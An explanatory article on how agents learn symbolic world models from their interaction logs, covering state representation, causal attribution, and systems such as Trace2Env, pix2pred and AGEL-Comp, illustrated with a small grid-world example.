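# Learning symbolic world models from agent experience: finding causes and generalising them into reusable rules

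## What a learned symbolic world model is

A symbolic world model is a set of explicit rules, or a program, that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. An agent is any program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a game player, a household robot or a language model that operates a web browser. The world model is learned if the agent builds it from a record of its own actions and their results, instead of receiving it from a programmer. Researchers want such models because a person can read them and correct a single faulty line, and because a computer can run them to test a plan before the agent acts on it. Learning the rules is difficult because a short record usually fits many different sets of rules, and the set the agent picks may fail in situations the record doesn't cover.

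### States, actions and transitions

A *state* is a description of the environment at one moment. A symbolic model represents it as a set of *literals*, single true-or-false statements about named objects. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *AGEL-Comp*, a design for agents that learn rules from unexpected outcomes, give the example at(agent, loc1), is(fire, loc1), is(coin, loc1), which means that the agent, a fire and a coin are all in the same place. Here "at" and "is" are *predicates*, which name the properties and relations used in literals. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as step onto a neighbouring cell. A *transition* is a record of one step, consisting of the state before, the action and the state after. The *interaction log* lists all the agent's transitions in order.

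A *world model* is then a function that takes a state and an action and returns a prediction of the next state:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $t$ counts steps and the hat marks a prediction. If the same action in the same state can have different outcomes, the model gives a probability for each possible next state, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) do in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Some definitions, such as the one in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026), also require the model to predict the reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. If the state includes something like the agent's health, predicting the next state already covers much of this.

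A world model has to predict what follows from the agent's actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, does not count a system as a world model if it only generates plausible video of the future, because a robot can do little with a prediction that doesn't match its own movements.

A *policy*, unlike a world model, is a function that takes a state and returns an action. An agent with a world model and a goal can work out a policy by simulating sequences of actions and choosing one that reaches the goal. If the goal changes, the agent keeps the model and searches again. If an agent has only a policy for collecting coins, that policy is of little use when the task changes to avoiding them.

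### One rule, and a network that does the same job

Here is a rule in words: if the agent steps onto a cell that contains fire, its health falls by 10. The presence of fire is the condition, and the loss of health is the effect. In Python, the rule and the movement itself might look like this:

```python
def predict(state, action):
    new = state.copy()                  # by default, nothing changes
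    if action.name == "step_onto":
        new.agent_cell = action.cell
        if "fire" in state.contents[action.cell]:
            new.health = state.health - 10
    return new
```

Because `action.cell` is a variable, the rule applies to any cell containing fire, including cells the agent has never visited. A rule with variables like this is called a *lifted rule*.

The line that copies the state saves the model from having to list every fact that an action leaves unchanged. Most actions leave most facts alone, so such a list would be hopelessly long. This is one form of what AI researchers call the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) settled it by convention in *STRIPS*, their first description of a planning program for a robot. Each rule names only the relations that an action affects, and everything else carries over. Their rule for pushing an object requires the robot and the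 object to be at the starting place, deletes those two facts, and adds two that put both at the destination. Under this convention, a learned model with no rule about lava predicts that lava is harmless.

A neural network can compute the same function from state and action to next state. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that express states as text, divides the field into systems in which a language model computes the next state itself and systems in which it writes code that computes the next state when run.

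The networks can be very accurate. Li and colleagues report about 99% accuracy on single steps in two structured text environments, one of household chores and one of simple science experiments. But accuracy in these environments levelled off only at around 20,000 recorded trajectories, or complete runs. Small errors also add up. If mistakes were independent, a model that is right 99% of the time would complete 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time. Deterministic code doesn't drift this way, but any mistake in it recurs every time the faulty line runs.

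The other large difference is that a symbolic model is easier to edit. A neural network spreads what it has learned across many numerical weights, and no single weight holds the fact that fire burns. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* that a learner can change one part of a program after one or a few new observations, which is hard to do with a neural representation.

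One drawback of code is that someone or something has to write it anew for each environment. It also suits only environments whose workings can be written as precise instructions, which probably rules out predicting how a website's visitors will react to a new page. A world model can also combine code with a language model. In *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, a language model assigns a likelihood to each candidate next state, and a set of weighted Python rules adjusts those likelihoods. Most rules output zero most of the time and affect the likelihoods only when their conditions hold.

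### What makes the model causal

Li and colleagues describe the role of a world model as "explicitly counterfactual", meaning that it predicts how the state would change if the agent took a given action, which requires more than fitting the agent's logged experience.

Suppose a cautious agent walks through fire only when it carries a shield, but the log doesn't record shields. Every step onto fire in the log is harmless. A model that learns only what usually follows each action will predict that fire is safe, and it will be right as long as the agent keeps carrying the shield through fire. But a planner that relies on this model will eventually send the agent through fire without the shield.

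The log supplies $P(s' \mid s, a)$, how often each outcome followed when the agent chose action $a$. Planning needs $P(s' \mid s, do(a))$, how often each outcome would follow if the agent took $a$ regardless of its usual reasons for choosing it. The two probabilities differ because the shield influences both the choice and the outcome, which makes it a *confounder*. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives the same problem for any model that receives only part of what the policy saw, and concludes that such a model should not be used for planning. The omitted observations become confounders, so the model's predictions may be wrong when the policy changes.

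*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that the two probabilities can differ only when three conditions hold together: the learner works from a fixed record, a different policy produced that record, and the learner cannot observe everything that mattered. If the paper is right, this difference may not be much of a problem for an agent that learns from its own log, because an agent that learns as it acts normally has access to whatever its choices depended on. But the log must keep all of that information, and a symbolic log may well not. For example, if the vocabulary has no predicate for shields, the log omits the shield even though the agent saw it.

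Even when nothing is hidden, an agent can be certain that stepping onto a cell reduced its health by 10 and still not know which feature of the cell caused the loss. If the cause was heat, a rule that attributes the damage to the colour red will predict perfectly in a world where everything hot is also red, but it will fail on a hot stove that has been painted white.

### A log of six steps

These difficulties appear even in a very small log. The agent below moves around a grid, and every action it takes is a step onto a neighbouring cell. The coin in a fire, with its loss of 10, comes from the example in Shahid and Rothe.

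| Step | Contents of the cell the agent steps onto | Goblin in an adjacent cell | Change in health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | No | 0 |
| 2 | Coin | No | 0 |
| 3 | Coin and fire | No | −10 |
| 4 | Lava | No | −10 |
| 5 | Empty | Yes | −10 |
| 6 | Coin | Yes | 0 |

The agent also knows two facts about the hazards: fire and lava are both hot, and both are red.

*Attribution* is the task of working out which action, object or condition produced a change. At step 3, the agent meets a coin and a fire and loses 10 health. The cause could be the fire, the coin, the two in combination, or a delayed effect of the coin from step 2. It could also be the agent's own action. The agent never stands still in these six steps, so we can't tell whether waiting beside a fire would also reduce its health.

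The agent also has to choose how general to make its rules. Suppose it has settled that the fire did the damage at step 3 and the lava at step 4. It could store separate rules for fire and lava, or a single rule about hot things, red things, or things that are both. These options all give the same predictions for the six steps, but they differ on a white-hot iron plate or a red carpet. An agent whose rules are too narrow has to get hurt by every new hazard before it learns to avoid it, while one whose rules are too broad will refuse to cross the carpet, even to reach the exit.

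**How should the agent treat chance?** The goblin is next to the agent at steps 5 and 6, but the agent loses health only at step 5. Goblins may miss sometimes. Or a coin in the cell at step 6 may have protected the agent, or the goblin may have been asleep then, which the log can't record. If a goblin hits with probability $p$, the chance of a hit at step 5 followed by a miss at step 6 is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. The rule "goblins always hit unless there is a coin" gives the same two outcomes a probability of 1. A learner that scores rules only by how well they fit the log will therefore prefer the coin rule, and it would do the same with almost any coincidence in the log. The agent also can't separate this question from attribution, because whether step 6 looks like luck depends on whether coins can be causes.

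### From hand-written operators to programs written by language models

The first rules of this kind were written by hand. In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) gave each operator a precondition and lists of facts to delete and add, and their program searched for a sequence of operators that reached a goal. (They used "world model" for the description of a single state; in present-day terms, the operators make up the world model.) Drescher (1991), in *Made-Up Minds*, introduced learning with the schema mechanism, inspired by Jean Piaget's theory of how infants come to understand objects. Ramstad (1993), in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, rebuilt the mechanism and describes how it works. A simulated robot with one hand and a movable gaze lives in a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with ten basic actions and about 140 on-off sensor readings. Its knowledge consists of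 schemas, each with a context, an action, a result and a measure of how reliably the result follows. A schema represents what would happen if the robot took the action, not whether the robot should take it. The robot starts with ten empty schemas, one per action. It compares how often each reading switches on after an action, such as a grasp, with how often it switches on otherwise, and learns that grasping tends to end with something in the hand. It then looks for conditions that make this result more reliable, and finds that one is an object already touching the fingers. Drescher's version ran on more than 4,000 processors, while Ramstad's reproduced its main results on a workstation. Because the sensor readings were fixed items without variables, the robot had to learn about each hand position separately.

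Theory-based reinforcement learning gives the learner much more to start with. Reinforcement learning is learning to act by trial and reward, and the theory-based kind adds general assumptions about objects, agents and causes, like those people bring to a new game. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent called EMPA that writes the rules of a video game in a small description language, scores candidate rule sets by how well they explain what it has seen, and plans how to bring together kinds of object it has not yet seen touch. Its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of 90 games, while a standard deep-learning agent was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. Much of that advantage comes from what the designers built in. EMPA receives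 its surroundings already divided into objects, assumes that the same interaction always has the same effect, and allows objects to affect one another only on contact, so it cannot directly state that a goblin hurts from the next cell and sometimes misses. Even so, with only ten classes of object the language allows more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ different games. Ahmed and colleagues explain that earlier systems were limited to such narrow languages because of the computation needed to search through possible programs. From 2024, starting with systems such as WorldCoder, researchers had large language models write the world model in ordinary Python, since a model trained on a great deal of code can propose a likely program without enumerating the alternatives. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) maintains a whole Python codebase as its current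 hypothesis about an unfamiliar game. It is instructed to test the code against all earlier observations after each change, and to replace special cases with simpler abstractions as evidence comes in. Python removes most limits on what a rule can express, but it also allows far more programs that fit the same few transitions.

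## Turning raw logs into states and symbols

The six-step log above already lists coins, fire and goblins, but a real agent's log usually holds grids of colour numbers, camera images or screens of terminal text. A person or program has to turn these into literals, because a rule can refer only to objects and properties that the literals describe.

### Pairing each action with its result

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and nobody tells it the rules, the goal or what its actions do. After one action, a game may show several animation frames before the agent can act again. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), a system that writes Python models of these games, labels every grid by its role, such as a frame the agent can act on, an animation frame, the end of a level or the start of a new one. It attaches each action only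 to the frame from which the agent chose it. A log that only listed grids in order would contain transitions that never happened. For example, the grid after a completed level shows a new level, and a learner that paired it with the last action might wrongly learn that moving right rearranges the walls.

An agent that uses software tools can send several calls at once, so the order of the results may not match the order of the calls. Many tools attach the same identifier to a call and its result, so the two can be matched. But if a file changes while two calls are running, the identifiers don't show which call changed it.

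The learner can store the whole next state or only the change. Li and colleagues note that a web page may contain thousands of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), while a click changes only a few elements. Descriptions of the change work about as well as full pages for comparing actions a few steps ahead, but their performance drops fastest as plans get longer.

### One grid, two choices of objects

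Here is a small observation, before and after the agent chooses "right". R is red, B is blue, and dots are background.

```
 Before         After "right"
. . . . .       . . . . .
. R B . .       . . R B .
. . . . .       . . . . .
```

If the learner treats each patch of a single colour as an object, there are two objects, and a natural rule is that the agent controls the red one, which pushes whatever is in its way. If the learner instead treats touching coloured cells as one object, a single red-and-blue object moved right and pushed nothing.

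Both rules reproduce the transition exactly, but they predict different results for "up". Under the first, only the red cell moves up, while under the second both cells do. Pressing "up" once would probably show which rule is correct. But if the code that extracts objects has already merged the two cells, the learner can't write the pushing rule until that code changes.

Researchers differ on how early to commit to objects. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026), another system for ARC-AGI-3, turns each grid into provisional object records, each with an identity, a type and fields such as position, colour, rotation and visibility. Lehmann and colleagues fix no such format in advance, because some of the games are easier to describe as a drawing tool, a counter or a set of cells that change by a common rule. Courtis and colleagues found some evidence for caution about committing early.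 They compared four ways of organising the model's code on one demanding game, and the version that forced rules into object types predicted unseen transitions least accurately. Wrong types chosen early also took a lot of work to repair.

The learner also needs relations between objects. For example, whether a move to the right succeeds depends on whether a wall is immediately to the player's right, which isn't a property of either object alone. Courtis and colleagues compute such relations from the object records at each step.

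The learner then has to track each object's identity. The pushing rule assumes that the blue patch after the action is the same object as the blue patch before it. A learner that doesn't link them would record that one blue object vanished and another appeared. OPINE-World first matches records by name and position, then pairs leftover records that share a name, and treats the rest as new or gone. This works when one crate moves, but if two identical crates move at once, the pairing might swap them, which matters if one hides a key. *Mind-Studio* (2026), which writes game simulators as code, includes object identity among the things a model should preserve to behave coherently from different starting states.

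### Carrying forward what is out of sight

Some of what determines the next state isn't visible. Lehmann and colleagues give the example of a scrolling game in which the agent sees identical grids at two places, but "right" leads to a different grid from each. If the learner computes its state from the current grid alone, the two places become one state, and a deterministic game looks random. They prove that, in general, if two histories could lead to different outcomes under the same future actions, an adequate state must differ between them even when the screens match. The hidden difference might be a timer, a carried item or a switch that the game doesn't draw.

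Their remedy is to build the state once, from the first grid of a level, and then update it with each recorded action instead of reading every new grid afresh. This preserves information but can't create it. In one game, a bar of 64 lit cells shows how many moves remain. With a budget of $M$ moves, the bar after $n$ actions has this many lit cells:

$$p_n = \text{round}\left(\frac{64(M-n)}{M}\right)$$

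After one action the bar shows 63 cells, which fits any budget from 43 to 127. After the second it shows 61, which narrows the range to 43 to 51. The true budget is 50, but the agent can't determine that yet. Lehmann and colleagues allow the model to list several possible next displays in such cases, and to make no prediction for cells that have not yet scrolled into view.

### A worldbook from tool-use logs

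Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, apply these steps to logs from terminals, websites, phones and business software. They assume the original system is no longer available and only the logs remain. Their method, Trace2Env, turns the logs into a *worldbook* of action and state variable definitions, recorded examples, and rules with references to the log steps that support them.

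The method pairs actions with results by call identifier or, if there is none, by their order in the log. A language model then reads one pair at a time, with some of the preceding history, and extracts the outcome, the facts the result establishes and the candidate effects on the state. Ordinary code keeps the original text unchanged. If it is unclear which action caused an effect, or if several actions ran concurrently, the method leaves the effect out.

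Next, the language model builds a common vocabulary. The extracted records may use "git" in one place and "repositories" in another for the same part of the state, so the model chooses one name and lists the other as an alias. It then proposes rules that refer to an action's arguments, such as "the file named in the command", rather than to one particular file. The model is then prompted to look for counterexamples. A supported rule must be consistent with every supplied transition for its action, and at least one unambiguous transition must exercise it. Its conditions must also be computable from the declared arguments and state. Only supported rules with a confidence of at least 0.55 become executable. The method caps the confidence of ambiguous transitions at 0.5, presumably so that they can't justify a rule alone. Rejected candidates stay in an archive.

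The table gives the results for six of the nine environments.

| Environment | Logs | Recorded turns | Candidate rules | Executable rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 20 | 334 | 12 | 3 |
| Websites | 50 | 501 | 28 | 18 |
| Dietary profiles | 16 | 335 | 21 | 6 |
| Online shop | 3 | 55 | 10 | 8 |
| Employee benefits | 15 | 202 | 26 | 13 |
| ALFWorld, a household text game | 40 | 836 | 23 | 17 |

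In total, 65 of 120 candidates became executable. The share was highest in the online shop, which had the fewest turns, possibly only because 55 turns gave the sceptical review few chances to find a counterexample.

To simulate the environment, a language model uses the worldbook and a running record of the current episode. The record tracks changes that the output may not show. For example, deleting a file may print nothing, but a later attempt to read it must fail. Anything missing from the record counts as unknown, so the model shouldn't predict "no such file" just because the record doesn't mention the file.

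Long and colleagues had another language model grade predicted observations from 0 to 100. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, Trace2Env averaged 75.9 over seven environments. The same model scored 69.5 without the logs and 73.8 when given similar raw turns from them. The difference was much larger over whole episodes of ALFWorld. When the language model alone simulated the game, an agent solved 97% of tasks, but its actions solved only 3% when replayed in the real game. With Trace2Env, the figures were 88% and 85%. In one case, the agent typed a "put" command that the real game doesn't accept. The language model alone reported success and continued the episode as if the command had worked, whereas Trace2Env predicted that nothing would happen, and the agent found the right command.

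The rules probably account for little of this on the terminal. Definitions of actions and state variables alone scored 62.1 there. Adding recorded examples raised the score to 64.2, and then adding rules and notes raised it by a further 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.6. Rules and notes without examples didn't help. The terminal is an unfavourable test, since only three of its rules were executable, and rules may matter more in ALFWorld. But Trace2Env never used a rule to make a prediction without the language model. The design permits this for rules with a confidence of at least 0.9 and an output template, but no rule in the reported worldbooks qualified. The worldbook is therefore a partly symbolic model, and a neural network still makes the predictions.

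### Predicates from camera images

Images don't come labelled with predicates, so the learner has to find its predicates as well as its rules. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. Its method, pix2pred, learns from a few demonstrations of a person using skills that the robot also has, such as grasping and wiping.

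The vision-language model looks at the images from each demonstration and proposes literals, such as "there are no objects on top of the coffee table". The method discards any that mention objects not in the demonstration, and replaces object names in the rest with variables. The same model then labels each predicate true or false in every image. Most domains produce more than 100 candidates, many of them near-duplicates such as "next to" and "touching". A search adds one predicate at a time, choosing the one that most improves a score for planning with the resulting rules, and stops when the gains become small. When Athalye and colleagues skipped this search and kept every candidate, the method failed entirely.

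On a Boston Dynamics Spot robot with new objects, rooms and goals, pix2pred produced a correct plan in 15 of 15 trials after six demonstrations of clearing and wiping a table. A vision-language model that planned directly from the same demonstrations succeeded in 11. After ten demonstrations of operating a juicer, the scores were 10 and 5. These samples are small. In every trial where pix2pred failed on the robot, the learned rules were right but its vision-language model had misread an image. In a simulated burger kitchen, about half the test tasks began with the robot already holding something, which never happened in training. Pix2pred had found a predicate for an empty hand, so the planner had the robot put the object down first.

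A general model can misread images, which is a reason to train a classifier for each predicate instead of asking the model every time. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. A language model proposes how each skill changes a predicate. For instance, picking something up makes "hand empty" false, and pushing a box leaves it unchanged. These before-and-after constraints replace hand-made labels. If the classifier can't satisfy them, the language model revises its proposal. Success rates were two to four times those of methods that relied only on the general model's proposals and judgments.

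*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) learns from only an image, an action number and the next image, without a language model or supplied objects. A neural network compresses each image into a discrete code. The codes become the nodes of a graph, and the recorded actions become its edges. A constraint solver then assigns each node a row of true-or-false values, and each action a set of preconditions and effects, so that the edges follow from them with as few exceptions as possible. Among solutions that tie, it prefers those with the fewest effects and then the fewest preconditions.

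The solver can't learn preconditions from the recorded transitions alone, because an action with no preconditions is consistent with every success. It therefore provisionally treats an action as impossible in any state where the log doesn't show it, and incurs a penalty for each exception. This is riskier than Trace2Env's convention that missing means unknown, since the robot may not have tried the action. Without objects, picking up the same cup from two places also counts as two unrelated actions, so nothing learned about one applies automatically to the other.

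### What systems receive ready-made

Many published systems start with much of this work already done. For pix2pred, a person writes a short description, such as "blue mop", of every relevant object in each new scene, and supplies the robot's skills. The method also assumes that all objects stay visible. Wang and colleagues supply the object types, the skills, and the predicates for goals and for fixed properties such as colour. *ExoPredicator* (2025), which learns models for robot planning, assumes a state that already contains every object feature its predicates could need. EMPA received its surroundings already divided into objects, and Courtis and colleagues point out that WorldCoder relied on a supplied symbolic description. *Twin* (2026), like *Tycho* and *OPINE-World*, attempts to write the model from raw grids. A high score with supplied objects shows that a system can find rules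 when given a suitable vocabulary, but is only weak evidence that it could find the vocabulary itself.

If the vocabulary lacks a property that affects an outcome, the outcome may look random. In an example from Courtis and colleagues, a player presses "right" ten times, moves six times and stays put four times. If the vocabulary has no relation for a wall on the player's right, all ten steps look the same, and the best available rule is that the move works 60% of the time. Adding that relation separates the six steps with an open cell, where the player always moved, from the four with a wall, where the player never moved.

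In a game known to be deterministic, mixed outcomes mean that something is wrong with the description of the state. The learner may have given the same type to a movable block and a fixed wall, matched objects wrongly between frames, or missed a hidden timer. OPINE-World tests candidate properties and accepts one only if it makes the outcomes sufficiently more predictable. It leaves exact position out of its general candidates because splitting the steps by position could explain almost any mixture by treating each case separately. In a game with real chance, such as one where goblins sometimes miss, mixed outcomes can occur even when the description is correct.

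The vocabulary can also lack a property without causing any errors on the log. Suppose heat causes the burns in the six-step log, but the vocabulary has a predicate for red and none for hot. The learner can write "red cells hurt" but not the correct rule. A *history check*, which runs the model over the whole log and lists the transitions it gets wrong, will find no error at the fire or the lava, since both are red.

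## Finding which action and condition caused an outcome

At step 3 of the six-step log, the agent steps onto a cell that holds a coin and a fire, and loses 10 health. Before the learner can write a rule, it has to answer three separate questions. The first is which action caused the loss, since the coin at step 2 might have been poisoned and taken a turn to act. The second is which feature of the state mattered, the fire or the coin. The third is whether the health would have fallen anyway, perhaps because the agent was starving. Answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, if the fire also burns anyone in the next cell, it may well have done the damage even though the step made no difference.

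### What counts as a cause of a single event

Answering any of the three questions requires a *counterfactual contrast*, a comparison between what happened and what would have happened if one thing had been different. The answer depends on the alternative chosen. For example, stepping onto the fire left the agent with 10 less health than stepping onto an empty cell would have, but no less than stepping onto lava would have.

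*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes general causal statements, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from *actual causation*, which concerns particular events. The rules of a world model are general statements, but a log contains only particular events, so the learner has to infer the rules from those events.

The simplest test for an actual cause is the but-for test used in law, under which A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when two causes are each sufficient for the outcome. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent, so neither passes the test.

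Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, handle such cases by applying the test under altered circumstances. If the arsonist had kept the match, the forest fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. By the same argument, so does the match. The hard part is deciding which alterations to allow. Halpern's later version allows none, and only lets other facts be held as they actually were. An event is then a cause of an outcome if:

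1. the event and the outcome both happened;
2. with the event changed, and some set of other facts held at their actual values, the outcome would not have happened;
3. no smaller part of the event meets these conditions.

By this definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it, because both would have to change to prevent the fire.

Holding facts fixed matters when one cause takes effect before another can. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so Suzy's throw is not a cause under the but-for test. But Billy's rock never hit the intact bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause.

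Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, describes the Halpern–Pearl definitions as by far the most influential, but also mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on them. A more basic difficulty for a learner is that the definitions presuppose a causal model, which it doesn't have yet. Halpern and Pearl stress that whether one event counts as a cause of another can differ between two closely related models. The learner can use the definitions to decide what to look for, but not how to find it.

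The definitions also count too many things as causes. In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) describe a robot pushing a block along a line while an obstacle sits far behind it. If the obstacle had been directly in front of the block, the block would not have moved. The obstacle's position therefore passes the but-for test, as would the position of every other object in a crowded room. A learner that accepted all of these as causes would include every object in its rules.

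Their alternative, the *functional actual cause*, divides the possible states into regions according to which variables the outcome depends on there. The obstacle is a cause only in the region where it could block the push. Their algorithm, JACI, learns these regions from recorded transitions. One neural network, $h$, looks at a state $s$ and selects some of its variables. Another, $f$, predicts the outcome $y$ from the selected variables alone. Training minimises

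$$\sum_i \Big( |h(s_i)| + \beta\,\lVert f(s_i, h(s_i)) - y_i \rVert \Big)$$

where $|h(s_i)|$ is the number of variables selected and $\beta$ sets how much prediction errors count. In a small version of the game Breakout, JACI's error rate in identifying causes was 3.6%, against 10% to 35% for three other methods. In a pushing task it was 13%, against 22% to 41%. This approach probably needs a long log, since the artificial test problems each had 90,000 training states. And since JACI only observes, it can't tell heat from redness if the two always occur together.

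### Minimal Contrastive Search

AGEL-Comp can learn from a single pair of experiences. Shahid and Rothe call its attribution method Minimal Contrastive Search. It works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the outcome differs from the one its model predicted. At step 3, the model predicts no change in health and the agent loses 10.
2. The perception module lists the literals that were true when the agent acted.
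3. The method searches the agent's memory for an experience in which the same action, or an equivalent one, had the *expected* outcome.
4. It subtracts the literals of that earlier state from those of the surprising state.
5. If exactly one literal is left, the method names it as the probable cause. Otherwise it returns nothing, and the agent learns no rule from the surprise.

A second stage then generalises the result using metarules, which are templates for the form a rule may take.

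It makes sense to require that the two states differ in a single literal, because if the world is deterministic and the description is complete, that difference must explain why the same action had different outcomes. The table shows what the method finds at steps 3, 4 and 5, assuming the agent has not yet learned anything that would have predicted the damage.

| Surprising step | Earlier step used for comparison | Literals left | Cause named |
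|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (coin, fire) | 1 (empty) | coin, fire | None |
| 3 (coin, fire) | 2 (coin) | fire | Fire |
| 4 (lava) | 1 (empty) | lava | Lava |
| 4 (lava) | 2 (coin) | lava | Lava |
| 5 (goblin adjacent) | 1 (empty) | goblin adjacent | Goblin |
| 5 (goblin adjacent) | 2 (coin) | goblin adjacent | Goblin |

The answers are sensible, but at step 3 the method succeeds only if it picks step 2 for the comparison. Shahid and Rothe give no rule for choosing among several matches. Trying all of them would be an easy fix here.

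The results also depend on how the literals are worded. The table describes each cell relative to the agent, as "the cell it steps onto", but AGEL-Comp's example uses literals with named places, such as is(fire, loc1). If a step at loc1 were compared with a safe step at loc2, every literal about loc1 would be left over, including the agent's position. If the log listed "hot" and "red" as separate literals, a fire would add three literals, and the method would return nothing at step 3 or step 4. A vocabulary rich enough to express the right rule therefore makes clean pairs harder to find.

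Clean pairs become very rare as states get larger. Suppose any two remembered states have an independent 10% chance of differing on each literal. About 27% of pairs then differ on exactly one literal if states have 20 literals, but only about 0.03% do if states have 100.

### Where the method returns nothing or names the wrong cause

Sometimes the memory contains no matching experience. AGEL-Comp keeps only a fixed number of recent experiences, so the useful one may have been discarded. If the agent's first step had been onto the fire, it would have had no earlier experience to compare with that step.

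**Missing protections.** The subtraction appears to be one-sided, in that it keeps literals present in the surprising state and absent from the earlier one, but not the reverse. Suppose the agent crosses a fire with a shield and is unhurt, then crosses another without the shield and loses 10 health. The surprising state contains fire, and the earlier one contains fire and a shield. Subtracting leaves nothing, so the method learns nothing, even though the missing shield is the only difference. If the second fire also has a coin in it, "coin" is the only literal left, and the method attributes the damage to the coin. A two-sided difference would find the shield in the first case and correctly return nothing in the second.

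Chance causes a different kind of error. After step 5 the agent expects an adjacent goblin to cost it 10 health, but at step 6 it stands next to a goblin, on a coin, and loses nothing. The method now looks for an earlier step that did cost 10. If it picks step 5, the coin is left over and gets the credit for protecting the agent. If it picks step 3, which had a coin and a fire, the *goblin* is left over, and the method credits the goblin with keeping the agent safe. If the goblin simply missed, both answers are wrong, and no single pair of experiences could reveal that. (OneLife, a system built for worlds with chance events, instead adjusts only the laws whose conditions held at that step.)

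The method misses delayed effects because it compares only the states in which the agent acted. If the coin at step 2 was poisoned and nothing in the state at step 3 records the poison, the method will still attribute the outcome to the fire. It also misses causes that the log never records, such as a trap hidden under the flames. Plans of several actions are a further problem because AGEL-Comp's pseudocode observes the state only once, before the plan begins, and stores that state with every action. If the plan is to approach a fire and then grab a coin, the comparison for an unexpected result of the grab uses the state from before the approach.

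A correct answer about the cause can still fit more than one rule. Steps 2 and 3 both involve a coin, and the log contains no fire without a coin, so the comparison supports "fire hurts when there is a coin" just as well as "fire hurts".

A surprise may come from a wrong number in a correct rule rather than from a missing cause. In *RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the system tries new numbers before it reconsiders what an object does, and accepts a revision only if it fits the episode's whole history better.

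### What AGEL-Comp's results support

Shahid and Rothe tested the whole system in Retro Quest, a two-dimensional adventure game they built for the purpose. Each agent played ten quests in one continuous session, and they ran each session with three random seeds. The agents used one of four fairly old language models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, LLaVA 1.6 or DeepSeek-VL. The baseline was the same language model without a lasting, explicit world model. They also tested two reduced versions of the system, one without the learner that writes new rules and one without the *neural theorem prover*, which checks the language model's plans against the rules before the agent acts.

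| Version | Quests completed, range across the four models | Completed on the first try, average |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 60% |
| Without plan checking | 87–100% | 22.5% |
| Without rule learning | 67–87% | 8.3% |
| Baseline | 63–87% | 3.3% |

Learning rules helped, since the version that could check plans but not learn did little better than the baseline. Checking plans mostly helped the agent get a quest right the first time. Without this check, the agent could learn that fire burns and still follow a plan that led it into a fire.

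The results provide much less evidence about attribution. Shahid and Rothe didn't test a version that kept the rule learner but replaced Minimal Contrastive Search with something simpler, such as asking the language model what went wrong. They also don't report how often the method identified the right cause. The system retracted some rules during play, so some of what it learned was presumably wrong. Their claim that the baseline fell to 0% on the "hard" and "very hard" levels is also hard to reconcile with the totals. If each of those levels had at least one of the ten quests, the baseline could have completed at most 80% overall, but it completed 87% with GPT-4o and 83% with Gemini.

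Their example rule also does less than it seems to. After the search blames the fire, the second stage produces this:

```
causes_damage(X) :- is_harmful(X).
```

It means that anything harmful causes damage. The learner derives it using is_harmful(fire) as background knowledge, so somebody has already told the agent that fire is harmful. The agent can use the rule to predict damage from lava only if somebody has told it that lava is harmful too. Elsewhere in the paper, is_harmful(fire) is listed as a learned clause instead. In that case, "harmful" is just a name for whatever has already hurt the agent, and the rule can't be used to predict anything about lava. The learner would have learned something more useful if it had been told which things are hot and had worked out that hot things cause damage.

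### Repeating the step from a restored state

A learner that can save and restore the environment can create a clean pair instead of searching its memory for one. To test whether the fire mattered at step 3, it restores the state before that step, removes the fire and steps onto the cell again. To test whether the coin was poisoned, it restores the state before step 2, avoids the coin and then steps onto the same burning cell.

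To find out whether the health would have fallen anyway, the learner restores the state and waits. This is a *do-nothing control*. If $E(s,a)$ is the state that the environment produces when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the effect of the action is the difference between

$$E(s, a) \quad \text{and} \quad E(s, \text{wait}).$$

Any change that occurs both when the agent acts and when it waits would have happened without the action. If the agent loses 10 health after a step but also loses 10 while waiting beside the fire, the step didn't cause the loss. Waiting can have effects of its own, such as a goblin attacking an agent that stands still, so comparing the action with several alternatives can help.

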